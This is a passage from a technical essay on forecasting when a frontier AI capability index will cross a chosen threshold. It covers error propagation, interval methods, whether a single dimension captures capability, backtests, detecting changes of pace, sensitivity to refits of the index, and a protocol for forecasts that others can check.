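Suppose the frontier is at 167 in September 2026, the threshold is 190 with a standard deviation of 7, and the frontier's growth rate is 14 points a year with a standard deviation of 2. Closing the 23-point gap takes 23/14 = 1.64 years, so the frontier would reach the threshold in late April 2028.

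The threshold's error contributes 7/14 = 0.50 years and the rate's error contributes 23 × 2/14² = 0.23 years. Together they give a standard deviation of √(0.50² + 0.23²) = 0.55 years, or between six and seven months. The threshold's error accounts for 82% of the variance. Halving it would reduce the standard deviation to 0.34 years, while knowing the rate perfectly would reduce it only to 0.50 years.

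The calculation has so far treated the frontier's score as exact. In September, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 was 6.4 points wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2. Adding an error of that size to the current score raises the standard deviation of the wait by about a week, from 0.55 to 0.57 years.

Error in the rate matters more for distant thresholds because it accumulates every year. In the table, only the threshold changes.

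| Threshold score | Wait | Error from the threshold | Error from the rate | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 1.6 years | 0.50 years | 0.23 years | 0.55 years |
| 216 | 3.5 years | 0.50 years | 0.50 years | 0.71 years |
| 240 | 5.2 years | 0.50 years | 0.74 years | 0.90 years |

The errors from the rate and the threshold are equal at a gap of 49 points. At larger gaps, the forecaster gains more from studying the rate than from refining the threshold, unless the threshold also becomes harder to place as it moves further away. That seems likely.

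### Why late errors are larger than early ones

Overestimating the rate causes a larger error in the date than underestimating it by the same amount, because the wait is calculated by dividing by the rate. The example uses a rate of 14 points a year. If the true rate is 18, the frontier reaches 190 about four months earlier than forecast, and if it is 10, about eight months later. The variance formula leaves out this asymmetry, so it implies that a forecast is as likely to be six months early as six months late.

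Fieller's theorem, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, gives a range that allows for this. If w is the true wait, the frontier gains exactly the gap in that time, so Δ − wr equals zero. The estimate of Δ − wr has a variance of (variance of Δ) + w² × (variance of r). The range therefore consists of every w that satisfies

(Δ − wr)² ≤ z² × [(variance of Δ) + w² × (variance of r)]

where z is 1.645 for a 90% range. In the hypothetical forecast, solving this gives waits from 0.80 to 2.68 years, or dates from June 2027 to May 2029. The range extends ten months before the central date and more than twelve months after it.

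The range has an upper end only if the rate's own 90% range excludes zero, which requires r² to be greater than z² × (variance of r). Otherwise, the data are compatible with a frontier that has stopped rising and never reaches the threshold. A rate of 14 with a standard deviation of 2 easily meets this condition, but a rate based on two neighbouring models may not. From Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to GPT-6 Astra in September, the frontier rose from 162.5 to 167, or about 19 points a year. If the two scores have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 2, the rate has a standard deviation of 12. Its 90% range then just includes zero, so a forecast based only on these two models would have an earliest plausible date but no latest one.

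Zhu had a similar problem in estimating the share of the quality-adjusted price decline that conventional price indices miss, because that share also has an uncertain rate in its denominator. Zhu gives an interval for the share only where the quality-adjusted decline is clearly faster than the conventional one, and otherwise reports how often randomly resampled data show it to be faster. A forecaster can likewise give the probability of a crossing by a certain year, even when the range of dates has no end. In the hypothetical forecast, the probability is 28% by the end of 2027 and 87% by the end of 2028.

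The median wait, reported with a range, summarizes such a distribution better than the mean. Suppose five equally plausible rates are 18, 14, 10, 6 and 0.1 points a year. For a gap of 23 points, the waits are 1.3, 1.6, 2.3, 3.8 and 230 years. Their mean is 48 years, almost entirely because of the last rate, while their median is 2.3 years. If the last rate were zero or negative, the mean would not exist, but the forecaster could count that case as "never" and the median would still be 2.3 years.

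### How anchor models pass on their errors

Epoch AI fixes the scores of the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Their capability is still uncertain, but fixing their scores shifts that uncertainty to the scores of all the other models.

The next table shows this with two invented posterior draws. A posterior draw is one plausible set of values from Epoch AI's Bayesian calculation. The two draws differ only in GPT-5's raw score, and the frontier rises by 0.55 raw units a year in both.

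| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raw score | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5, raw score | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Frontier, raw score | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Threshold, raw score | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Frontier, ECI | 170.0 | 165.6 |
| Threshold, ECI | 190.0 | 183.3 |
| Rate, ECI points a year | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| Wait | 1.45 years | 1.45 years |
| Wait if the threshold stays at 190 | 1.45 years | 2.00 years |

GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI in both draws, so the difference in its raw score shows up in the frontier's ECI. The wait is the same in both draws if the threshold is rescaled along with the scores. Holding the threshold at 190 makes the wait in the second draw more than six months longer, even though the two draws agree on the frontier, the threshold and the rate in raw units.

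Errors of this kind grow with distance from the anchors. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scores 149.6, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which scores 162.5. The number and difficulty of the benchmarks also matter, so the anchors may not be the only reason. On Zhu's scale, which uses a benchmark as its reference point, the most capable models have the smallest errors. Zhu had expected the opposite, but found that developers and leaderboards test these models on more benchmarks.

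### When the index changes its past

Each refit of the index can change old scores. In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced its statistical method with a Bayesian one. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists the benefits as better-justified error margins and direct comparisons between models. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. At 14 points a year, one point corresponds to 26 days of progress.

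Individual scores can change more. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 167 points in September to 169 in November, although the model had not changed. With the threshold still at 190, the hypothetical crossing date would be seven weeks earlier. If the threshold is 80% on a named benchmark, the forecaster should recalculate it from the same edition of the index as the frontier's score, which may remove part of the shift.

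Sometimes reaching a fixed score is itself the event people want to predict. In Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, traders choose between ranges such as 170–175. The rules use Epoch AI's official scores at the end of the year. If the meaning of the scores changes, the person settling the question may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous. A forecast with a fixed threshold needs a similar rule, set in advance.

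The date also depends on the starting point, which forecasters have to reconsider when a new model is released. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on its release on 9 November 2026. At 14 points a year from that score, the index would reach 190 around the end of December 2027, almost four months earlier than in the hypothetical forecast. Epoch AI's trend line from September is only at 168 in mid-November, and starting there gives June 2028. The record is the better starting point if Claude Fable 5.2's lead over the trend will last, but the trend line is better if the lead is temporary or partly an error in the score. Bogaart and colleagues note that the score is just one data point.

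### Errors that are not independent

The frontier's score and the rate usually come from the same models. If the latest model's score is too high, the gap looks too small and the line through the scores looks too steep. Both errors make the date too early, so they reinforce each other. The full formula has an extra term for this:

variance of w ≈ (variance of Δ)/r² + Δ² × (variance of r)/r⁴ − 2Δ × (covariance of Δ and r)/r³

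The covariance measures how much two errors move together. Here it is negative, because an error that shrinks the gap also raises the rate, so the extra term increases the variance. Suppose the current score and the rate each have a standard deviation of 2, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. If the threshold is exact, the correlation raises the standard deviation of the wait from 0.27 to 0.33 years. If the threshold has a standard deviation of 7, the correlation adds only about ten days.

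Thresholds can also depend on the other two numbers. For example, the coding-uplift threshold of 188 is the frontier's projected level after 21 months. A higher rate raises this threshold just enough to keep the wait at 21 months. A forecaster who varied the rate but kept the threshold at 188 would add uncertainty that the uplift method does not contain.

### Computing the date within each draw

The forecaster can avoid working out these correlations separately by calculating the whole forecast inside each posterior draw:

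1. Take the capabilities of all models from one draw, find the models that set records in that draw, and fit the trend to them.
2. Work out the threshold from its definition, using the same draw. If it also depends on something outside the index, such as a required time horizon, pick a value at random from the plausible range.
3. Calculate the crossing date and store it.
4. Repeat this for every draw and report the median and percentiles of the stored dates.

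The zero and unit cancel within each draw, so the anchors no longer matter. The record holders can differ between draws. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, so Claude Opus 5.5 would be ahead in about 28% of draws.

Epoch AI's September analysis came close to this procedure, although it predates the Bayesian index. Epoch AI refitted the index to 500 random resamples of the data (bootstrap samples) and fitted a line to the frontier in each version. It then added the scatter of the models around that line to get a 90% band for the next record-setting model.

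The dates when the edges of the band reach a given score form a rough range for that score. The upper edge reaches 166 in late May 2026, the central line in late September and the lower edge in late December. This range spans seven months, even though the threshold has no error of its own and is only 3.5 points above the June record. The band is probably too narrow for more distant thresholds, because the formula treats the slope in each sample as exact.

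Zhu's price index is a documented example of carrying score errors through a whole calculation. Zhu drew 20 plausible values of each model's capability and computed the index once for each set. Zhu then combined the results by Rubin's rules, a standard method for such repeated calculations. The combined estimate is the average of the 20 results, and its variance is

average variance within a set + (1 + 1/20) × variance between the sets

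The variance between the sets shows how much uncertainty in the capability scores affects the forecast date. When the distribution of waiting times is skewed, percentiles of the stored dates are more suitable than this formula, but the principle is the same.

Drawing plausible values does not remove every error. Zhu's draws used benchmark scores but not prices, which weakened the estimated relation between capability and price to 61% of its strength with point estimates. Zhu's main estimate of the price decline is therefore lower than the one that treats the scores as exact. A third method, which pulls uncertain scores towards the average of models that appeared at the same time, gave a decline between the two, about 53% a year. Zhu does not know which method is correct.

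The trend in the index is less vulnerable to this problem, because release dates are known exactly and Epoch AI's starting assumptions do not pull capabilities towards a common average. But the problem can affect a threshold if the forecaster predicts time horizons or revenue from uncertain index scores. The earlier conversion used 4.5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, with a marker 3.8 doublings away. If score errors weakened that relation by 10%, the marker would seem to be 19 points away instead of 17, and the forecast would be about seven weeks too late.

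### What a statistical range leaves out

All these calculations assume that the equation behind the index is right and that the trend has the chosen shape. Taking more draws makes the resulting range more precise but does not test those assumptions.

An ordinary straight-line fit through the 13 record-setting models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 gives a rate with a standard error of about 0.6 points a year, which would contribute less than a month to the error in the date. The hypothetical forecast uses an error of 2 points a year instead, because published rates also differ in their starting dates and curves, and because the trend may change. The choice of 2 is a judgement, and it raises the contribution to almost three months.

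Zhu's intervals have the same limitation. The estimated price decline also depends on the treatment of errors and the choice of linking benchmarks, so Zhu concludes that its size is more uncertain than any one interval indicates.

The effect is larger in forecasts for human thresholds. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab assumed that a single score was the right description of capability when it gave a ten-month interval for reaching its Top Performers threshold. When *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* scored four abilities separately, the dates spread much further apart. A posterior interval also doesn't account for the objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the modelling assumptions determine the gaps between scores.

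A forecaster can calculate the date under several models and mix the results, giving each model a weight. The AI Futures Project does this with its time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods. The mixture accounts for disagreement between the methods but not for errors they all share, and the weights are personal judgements.

### Widening the range by judgement

Forecasters therefore often adjust a model's output by hand. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, three members did so in different ways when forecasting the Automated Coder.

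Eli Lifland set his dates later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes in it. He had done the same with an earlier model, which gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, when his own median was 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate, though neither date has arrived. His latest adjustment is smaller because he considers the new model better tested. He also allowed for a possible shortage of training data, since the model assumes that data improves as fast as algorithms do.

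Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its probability of reaching the milestone by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The probability of reaching it between those dates stayed at about 20%, while the probability of not reaching it by January 2035 roughly doubled, from just over 10% to 20%.

A similar adjustment to the hypothetical forecast shows why the median alone is not enough. Suppose the forecaster gives a 10% probability that the method is wrong and the threshold is more than ten years away. The median wait rises by only about a month, from 1.64 to 1.72 years. But the 95th percentile rises from 2.7 years to more than ten, and the probability of a crossing by the end of 2028 falls from 87% to 79%.

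By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because events had kept up reasonably well with *AI 2027*, and he was slightly more confident than the model because the three methods agreed. The methods share inputs, so their agreement justifies at most a slightly narrower range.

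## How can the assumptions be tested?

Forecasters who widen a range by judgement are guessing how wrong their assumptions might be, and tests can replace part of that guess. When they forecast a crossing date, they assume that one number describes capability well enough and that the trend will continue, or at least that they would notice a change of pace in time. They also assume that reasonable changes to the index would not move the date much, and that the conversion from index scores to the threshold holds for better models. Researchers have partly tested these assumptions, but mostly by comparing scores instead of dates.

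### Does one number describe capability?

The most direct test compares the benchmark scores that the index predicts with the actual scores. Ho and colleagues found an average R² of 0.71 to 0.81 on well-covered benchmarks, so one number accounts for most of the differences between models. But this test uses the same scores that were used to build the index, and an average cannot show whether the errors are random or follow a pattern.

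In a post for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for a pattern in essentially the same data. This method finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second combination that captures the most of what remains, and so on. According to Ho and colleagues, two components explained most of the variation. The first roughly matched their index. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because models that rank high on it are good at programming but weak at vision and maths, a common profile among Anthropic's Claude models.

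In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested in two ways whether a second component matters and got opposite answers from the same scores. The scores came from the 6 July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model under the same conditions. Zhu used 12 benchmarks. Four, which Zhu calls economic, imitate paid work such as professional tasks and banking procedures. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. The main tests used the 96 model configurations (each one model at one setting) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

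The structural test measures how many dimensions the scores share. The first component captured 79% of the variation and the second about 8%. Zhu also analyzed same-sized tables of random numbers, and in 95% of them the second component captured at most about 13%. The real scores' second component captured less, so Zhu's rule kept only one dimension, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one.

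For the predictive test, Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, first using their plain average and then using three separate ability scores. Zhu divided the models into five groups and predicted each group's scores with formulas estimated only on the other four. On the economic benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variation and the three ability scores explained 81%. Using the three scores reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), in units where the variance of each benchmark is 1. Predictions for the other eight benchmarks improved by a similar amount.

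The two tests give different results because a component that accounts for 8% of the variation is too small to stand out from chance among 96 configurations but can still improve predictions slightly. Zhu therefore recommends running both and reporting which one a benchmark passed.

The predictive result also has limits. The gain appeared with linear prediction methods, which fitted the data best, but reversed with two methods based on decision trees. Zhu also predicted each economic benchmark partly from the other three, so the test does not show whether economic benchmarks as a group contain information that the rest lack. The single index was a plain average of scores, not the ECI. Still, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab found a similar result on other data, with its four-ability version predicting held-out scores much better than a single number did.

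In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used more detailed data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the answers that more than 4,000 models gave to individual questions. They compared six possible structures, including a single general ability, a separate ability for each of the six benchmarks, and a mixture of both. They preferred the mixture, in which each answer depends on both a general and a benchmark-specific ability. The general ability was strong and stable, but they call a purely one-dimensional model untenable. Some questions were more closely related than even the best structure could explain. Treating the answers to such questions as independent evidence makes error margins too narrow.

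Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general ability after adjusting for differences such as who had submitted each model and how it was tuned. The overall order stayed similar to the original, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but only one model from the original top 1% was still in the top 1%. This is their most worrying result for forecasters, because a frontier trend consists entirely of models at the top. However, these were openly available models, many of them variants of the same few originals, and the leading companies' best models may be easier to tell apart.

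### What a second dimension does to a date

A second dimension matters most if the threshold is for a single field. Suppose that a model's programming ability equals its general score plus a specialisation bonus, and that the programming threshold is 190. The best model has a general score of 167 and a bonus of 3, and the general score rises by 14 points a year.

| Forecast based on | Gap | Rate per year | Wait |
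|---|---|---|---|
| General score only | 23 | 14 | 20 months |
| Programming, with a constant bonus | 20 | 14 | 17 months |
| Programming, with a bonus that grows by 3 points a year | 20 | 17 | 14 months |

A constant bonus shifts the forecast date by a fixed amount, and a forecaster can correct for it by measuring the bonus today. A growing bonus changes the rate of progress, so the error is larger for dates further in the future. The general index can fit today's scores well in both cases, so a high R² does not rule out a growing bonus.

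Forecasters can avoid the problem in software engineering and mathematics by using the narrower indices that Epoch AI publishes for those fields. A programming forecast that uses the software index must take the frontier, the rate and the threshold from it, because a score of 190 may not mean the same thing on the broader index. A narrower index also has fewer benchmarks, so each one influences the result more. If the broader and narrower indices give dates a few months apart, the choice hardly matters, but if the dates are years apart, the forecaster has to decide which abilities the milestone requires.

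### Does the trend continue?

A backtest compares what happened after a past date with a forecast made from data up to that date. Ho and colleagues extended the frontier trend from the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year.

The cutoff date was deliberately chosen to be difficult. OpenAI released its first reasoning models later that month, and every model that set a record after the cutoff was a reasoning model. A straight line through earlier models could not have included their effect. The small error is therefore encouraging, but it comes from one date and one year. A stricter backtest would repeat the forecast from many starting dates, each time refitting the index using only the benchmark results published by then, because later results, which the forecaster could not have known, can change the scores of old models.

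Forecasters who had used only the slow pace from before April 2024 would have done much worse. Adding 0.352 units a year to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's raw score of 1.81 in June 2024, they would have forecast 2.21 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 2.65. They would have forecast 2.65 for November 2026, 15 months too late.

We can also roughly check the newer rates against the models released since then. Ho and colleagues estimated their rates in 2025, so their estimates did not use the 2026 scores. The table starts from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 and projects later scores at both the average rate for the whole period (13.1 ECI points a year) and the faster rate since April 2024 (16.4).

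| Date in 2026 | Forecast at 13.1 a year | Forecast at 16.4 a year | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August | 164.0 | 167.5 | 162.5 |
| 3 September | 164.1 | 167.6 | 167 |
| 9 November | 166.5 | 170.6 | 174 |

A single date is a poor basis for judging a trend. On 31 August, both forecasts were too high and the slower one was closer. Three days later, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, the faster one was almost exactly right. By November, both were too low, although about two points of the shortfall may come from Epoch AI's change of method. It is more useful to compare the predicted and actual dates for reaching several scores. For a score of 167, the slower forecast's date was almost three months too late and the faster one's was two weeks too early.

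### A backtest of six methods

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a general measure of capability improves forecasts of benchmark scores. It compares six methods. Two predict a benchmark score directly, from either the release date or the amount of training computation. The other four first predict a general measure with a straight line and then convert it into a benchmark score with an S-curve, much as one would with the ECI. The general measure is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena or the first principal component of other benchmark scores.

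The study used 38 models and six benchmarks. It sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the second. It then used the two oldest groups to predict the third, and the three oldest to predict the fourth. The table gives each method's typical error (root mean squared error) on frontier models, in percentage points.

| Prediction starts from | Direct | Through Elo | Through the principal component |
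|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Using the principal component as an intermediate step reduced the error of a date-based forecast by about a third. This supports the basic idea of an index, since the better forecasts assumed a straight line in general capability instead of an S-curve over time. But each comparison included few frontier models, and some test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

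An error of 8.2 points in a benchmark score leads to a larger error in the forecast date when the benchmark's S-curve is shallower. In the middle of the curve, it corresponds to 1.6 ECI points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, or about six weeks of progress at 13.1 ECI points a year. On a benchmark as shallow as WeirdML, it corresponds to 4.1 ECI points, or almost four months.

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast three benchmarks of longer tasks that models work through by themselves: SWE-bench Verified (programming), Cybench (cybersecurity) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research). They used release dates and Elo ratings because these were public for almost all frontier models. The forecasts also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best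 public one.

| Benchmark and scaffold | Forecast for January 2026 | Threshold | Forecast date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple | 54% | 90% | January 2028 |
| SWE-bench Verified, best public | 87% | 90% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench, simple | 55% | 90% | June 2027 |
| Cybench, best public | 66% | 90% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
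| RE-Bench, simple | 0.73 | 1 (expert level) | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

By January 2026, the best SWE-bench Verified score announced by a major developer was about 81%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5. The forecast of 87% was about six percentage points too high, which is within the typical error of the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, because their method did not account for models that compute for longer before answering. The forecast of 54% is harder to check, because someone would have to run models from early 2026 with the same simple scaffold.

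The benchmark also became less trustworthy. The Decoder reported that OpenAI audited 138 of its problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A score above 90% could therefore reflect memory as well as skill, so the date forecast for that score no longer corresponds to a clear level of ability.

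### Would a change of pace be noticed?

Ho and colleagues tested this with invented data, so they knew the right answer. They simulated 600 models released over ten years and 30 benchmarks that became harder at a steady pace. At the start of 2027, the models began to improve twice as fast. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, with some noise in its results. Ho and colleagues then fitted the index to the scores, drew two connected straight lines through the frontier, and flagged an acceleration if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set factor.

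With moderate noise, this method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models had accelerated. That is fast, given how little the frontier changes in that time. If the frontier normally gains 14 points a year, three months at double speed add only 3.5 extra points, less than twice the typical error of a single recent score. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster if all models had accelerated than if only a quarter had.

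However, the method raised many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. Suppose the pace really doubles in 10% of periods and the method never misses it. In 1,000 periods, it would report all 100 accelerations but also raise 342 false alarms, so only 23% of its alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation, alongside other evidence.

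On the real data, the method would have missed the 2024 acceleration that analysts still debate, because the estimated factor of 1.95 was just below the detection threshold of 2.

The simulation also did not test the main objection to the 2024 result. Its models were given benchmarks at random, while real models are mostly tested on benchmarks from their own period. Its benchmarks also all followed the logistic curve that the index assumes. A better simulation would give newer benchmarks steeper curves, test models mostly on benchmarks from their own period, and keep the pace of progress constant. If the method detected an acceleration anyway, part of the 2024 break could come from the benchmarks. If it did not, Lewis's explanation would become less likely.

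### Does the date survive changes to the index?

The choice of curve and benchmarks affects the gaps between scores, so a forecaster should refit the index in several reasonable ways and see how much the forecast date changes. Comparing the scores is not enough, because a refit can change every score without changing the date, or leave past scores nearly unchanged and still move a distant date considerably.

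Ho and colleagues published several refits, but mostly compared scores, rates or the quality of the fit.

| Change to the index | What they published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A straight line instead of the S-curve | How well each fits the data | Crossing dates |
| Random sets of benchmarks | Rates from 0.43 to 0.64 units a year | Dates with the threshold recalculated for each set |
| A different benchmark to fix the zero and unit | Scores, which mostly change very little | Crossing dates |
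| A different minimum number of benchmarks per model | Similar scores, with more outliers at a lower minimum | Crossing dates |
| Including data from before 2023 | A rate of 0.42 units a year and new scores for major models | A date, which readers can calculate |
| Splitting a benchmark into two halves | An explanation of the problem | The test itself |
| A separate curve shape for each benchmark | Nothing | The test itself |

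The refit with older data shows why the threshold has to be recalculated. The rate of progress falls from 0.55 to 0.42 raw units a year. If the threshold is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above GPT-4, a forecaster who keeps the old gap of 1.05 units will find that the wait grows from 23 to 30 months. But in the new fit GPT-4 scores 1.62 and GPT-5 scores 2.61, so the gap is 0.99 units and the wait is 28 months. Mixing two versions of the index caused about a quarter of the apparent delay. The remaining five months reflect a real difference between the two fits' estimates of the pace of progress, although the older data are sparse.

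Splitting a benchmark in two is an easy test because the correct result is known in advance. The two halves contain the same answers as the whole, so the forecast date should stay the same. Suppose, as a simplified example, that an index averages the yearly gains on two benchmarks, and that models gain 10 points a year on one and 4 on the other. The index rises by 7 points a year, and a gap of 28 points takes four years. If the developer publishes the first benchmark as two tests, and models gain 10 points a year on each, the average becomes (10 + 10 + 4)/3 = 8, and the same gap takes three and a half years. A forecaster could split each major benchmark in turn and report the largest shift in the date.

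The most demanding of these tests would give each benchmark its own curve. The forecaster has to limit how much the curves may differ, because if they could take any shape, any date would be possible. One way is to add one parameter per benchmark that makes its curve rise faster at one end than at the other. If the forecast date hardly changes as these parameters vary within the range consistent with the data, assuming a common curve is harmless for that forecast.

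All of these refits reuse the same answers, so they can't reveal errors in the answers themselves. Jo and Wilson point out that AI models react to superficial changes in wording, but benchmark designers usually write only one version of each question. The resulting errors may be systematic, so they may not average out over many questions. To test for these errors, an evaluator would have to reword the questions and run the models again.

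### Does the conversion hold for later models?

A conversion from index scores to time horizons, coding uplift or revenue has to work for models that do not exist yet, so it should be tested on models released after those used to fit it.

Ho and colleagues fitted their time-horizon formula to a random 60% of the models and tested it on the other 40%. If the relation between capability and time horizon had changed in the last year, the formula would already have been fitted to some models from after the change, and the test could have missed part of it. To imitate a real forecast, they could have fitted the formula to the oldest 60% and predicted the newest 40%.

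The same test shows why a forecaster should not rely on a single benchmark for the conversion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench, a regularly updated general benchmark, predicted the time horizons of the held-out models so badly that R² was negative, which means that guessing the average horizon for every model would have been more accurate.

For Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, METR's measurement was 0.74 doublings above the formula's prediction. At 4.5 ECI points per doubling, this error is 3.3 points, or three months of progress at 13.1 points a year. We can't tell from one model whether the formula is drifting or Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually good at METR's tasks. Errors in the same direction for several later models would be strong evidence of drift.

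A fair test also has to leave METR's results out of the index. The ECI now includes time horizons, so a model with a surprisingly long horizon gets a higher ECI, which then predicts a longer horizon. This would make the formula look more accurate than it is. Even a fair test covers only horizons that METR can measure reliably, but each new set of longer tasks would let the forecaster test the conversion at longer horizons.

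Forecasters can test predictions of coding uplift and revenue the same way, by writing down what the formula predicts from the current ECI before a company publishes its next survey or revenue figure. Revenue is easier to check because companies report it more often and in a comparable unit, but a correct prediction would not show that the revenue target chosen for the milestone is right.

### A protocol for a forecast that others can check

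Few forecasts of ECI scores are old enough to judge. Ho and colleagues' own extrapolation runs to October 2028, and the Manifold market on the highest score of 2026 uses the scores at the end of the year. A forecaster who wants a later reader to be able to judge a date has to settle several things in advance:

1. **The index.** Name the edition and save a copy of the scores. Epoch AI publishes the code for the ECI, so the forecaster can save the exact version of that too.
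2. **The threshold.** Give the rule as well as the number, for example "80% on this benchmark, converted with the slope and difficulty in the saved edition". State whether later refits will change the number.
3. **The trend.** Name the models, the first and last dates and the shape of the curve, and choose them before calculating any crossing date.
4. **The event.** Specify whether it is a public release or the end of training inside a company, which model settings and scaffolds count, and whether the forecast allows for pauses.
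5. **The source that decides.** Name the page and the day on which someone will read the score, and say what happens if Epoch AI changes the scale or stops publishing the index.
6. **The probabilities.** Give the chance of a crossing by several dates, including the chance that it has not happened by the last one.

Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers document and justify the modelling decisions behind an evaluation. A forecaster could publish these six points in a similar form.

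Even when a test is planned in advance, a small choice can change its result. Zhu predicted that adjusting for release dates would lower the main component's share of the common variation by at least 15 percentage points. It fell by 14.9 points, and Zhu reported that the prediction had failed. But Zhu had used one row per configuration instead of one row per model, as planned. With the planned method, the share fell by 24.1 points and the prediction held. Readers can see that the result depended on this choice because Zhu published both the plan and the deviation.

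Once the dates have passed, the forecaster can calculate a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and what happened, counting 1 for a crossing and 0 for none. Lower is better. The hypothetical forecast gave a 28% chance of reaching 190 by the end of 2027 and an 87% chance by the end of 2028. If the frontier reaches 190 during 2028, the score is

(0.28² + (0.87 − 1)²)/2 = 0.05

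If it does not reach 190 by the end of 2028, the score is 0.42. Somebody who answered 50% to both questions would score 0.25 either way.

A single forecast about a distant threshold gives very little evidence about a method, because even a poor method can be right once by luck. The forecaster can learn faster by also predicting, every three months, whether the record will rise by at least 3.5 points in the next three months. Two years would produce eight results, although neighbouring ones would not be fully independent. These short forecasts test only the trend. The forecaster can also test the threshold by predicting the time horizon of each new record-setting model before METR measures it.
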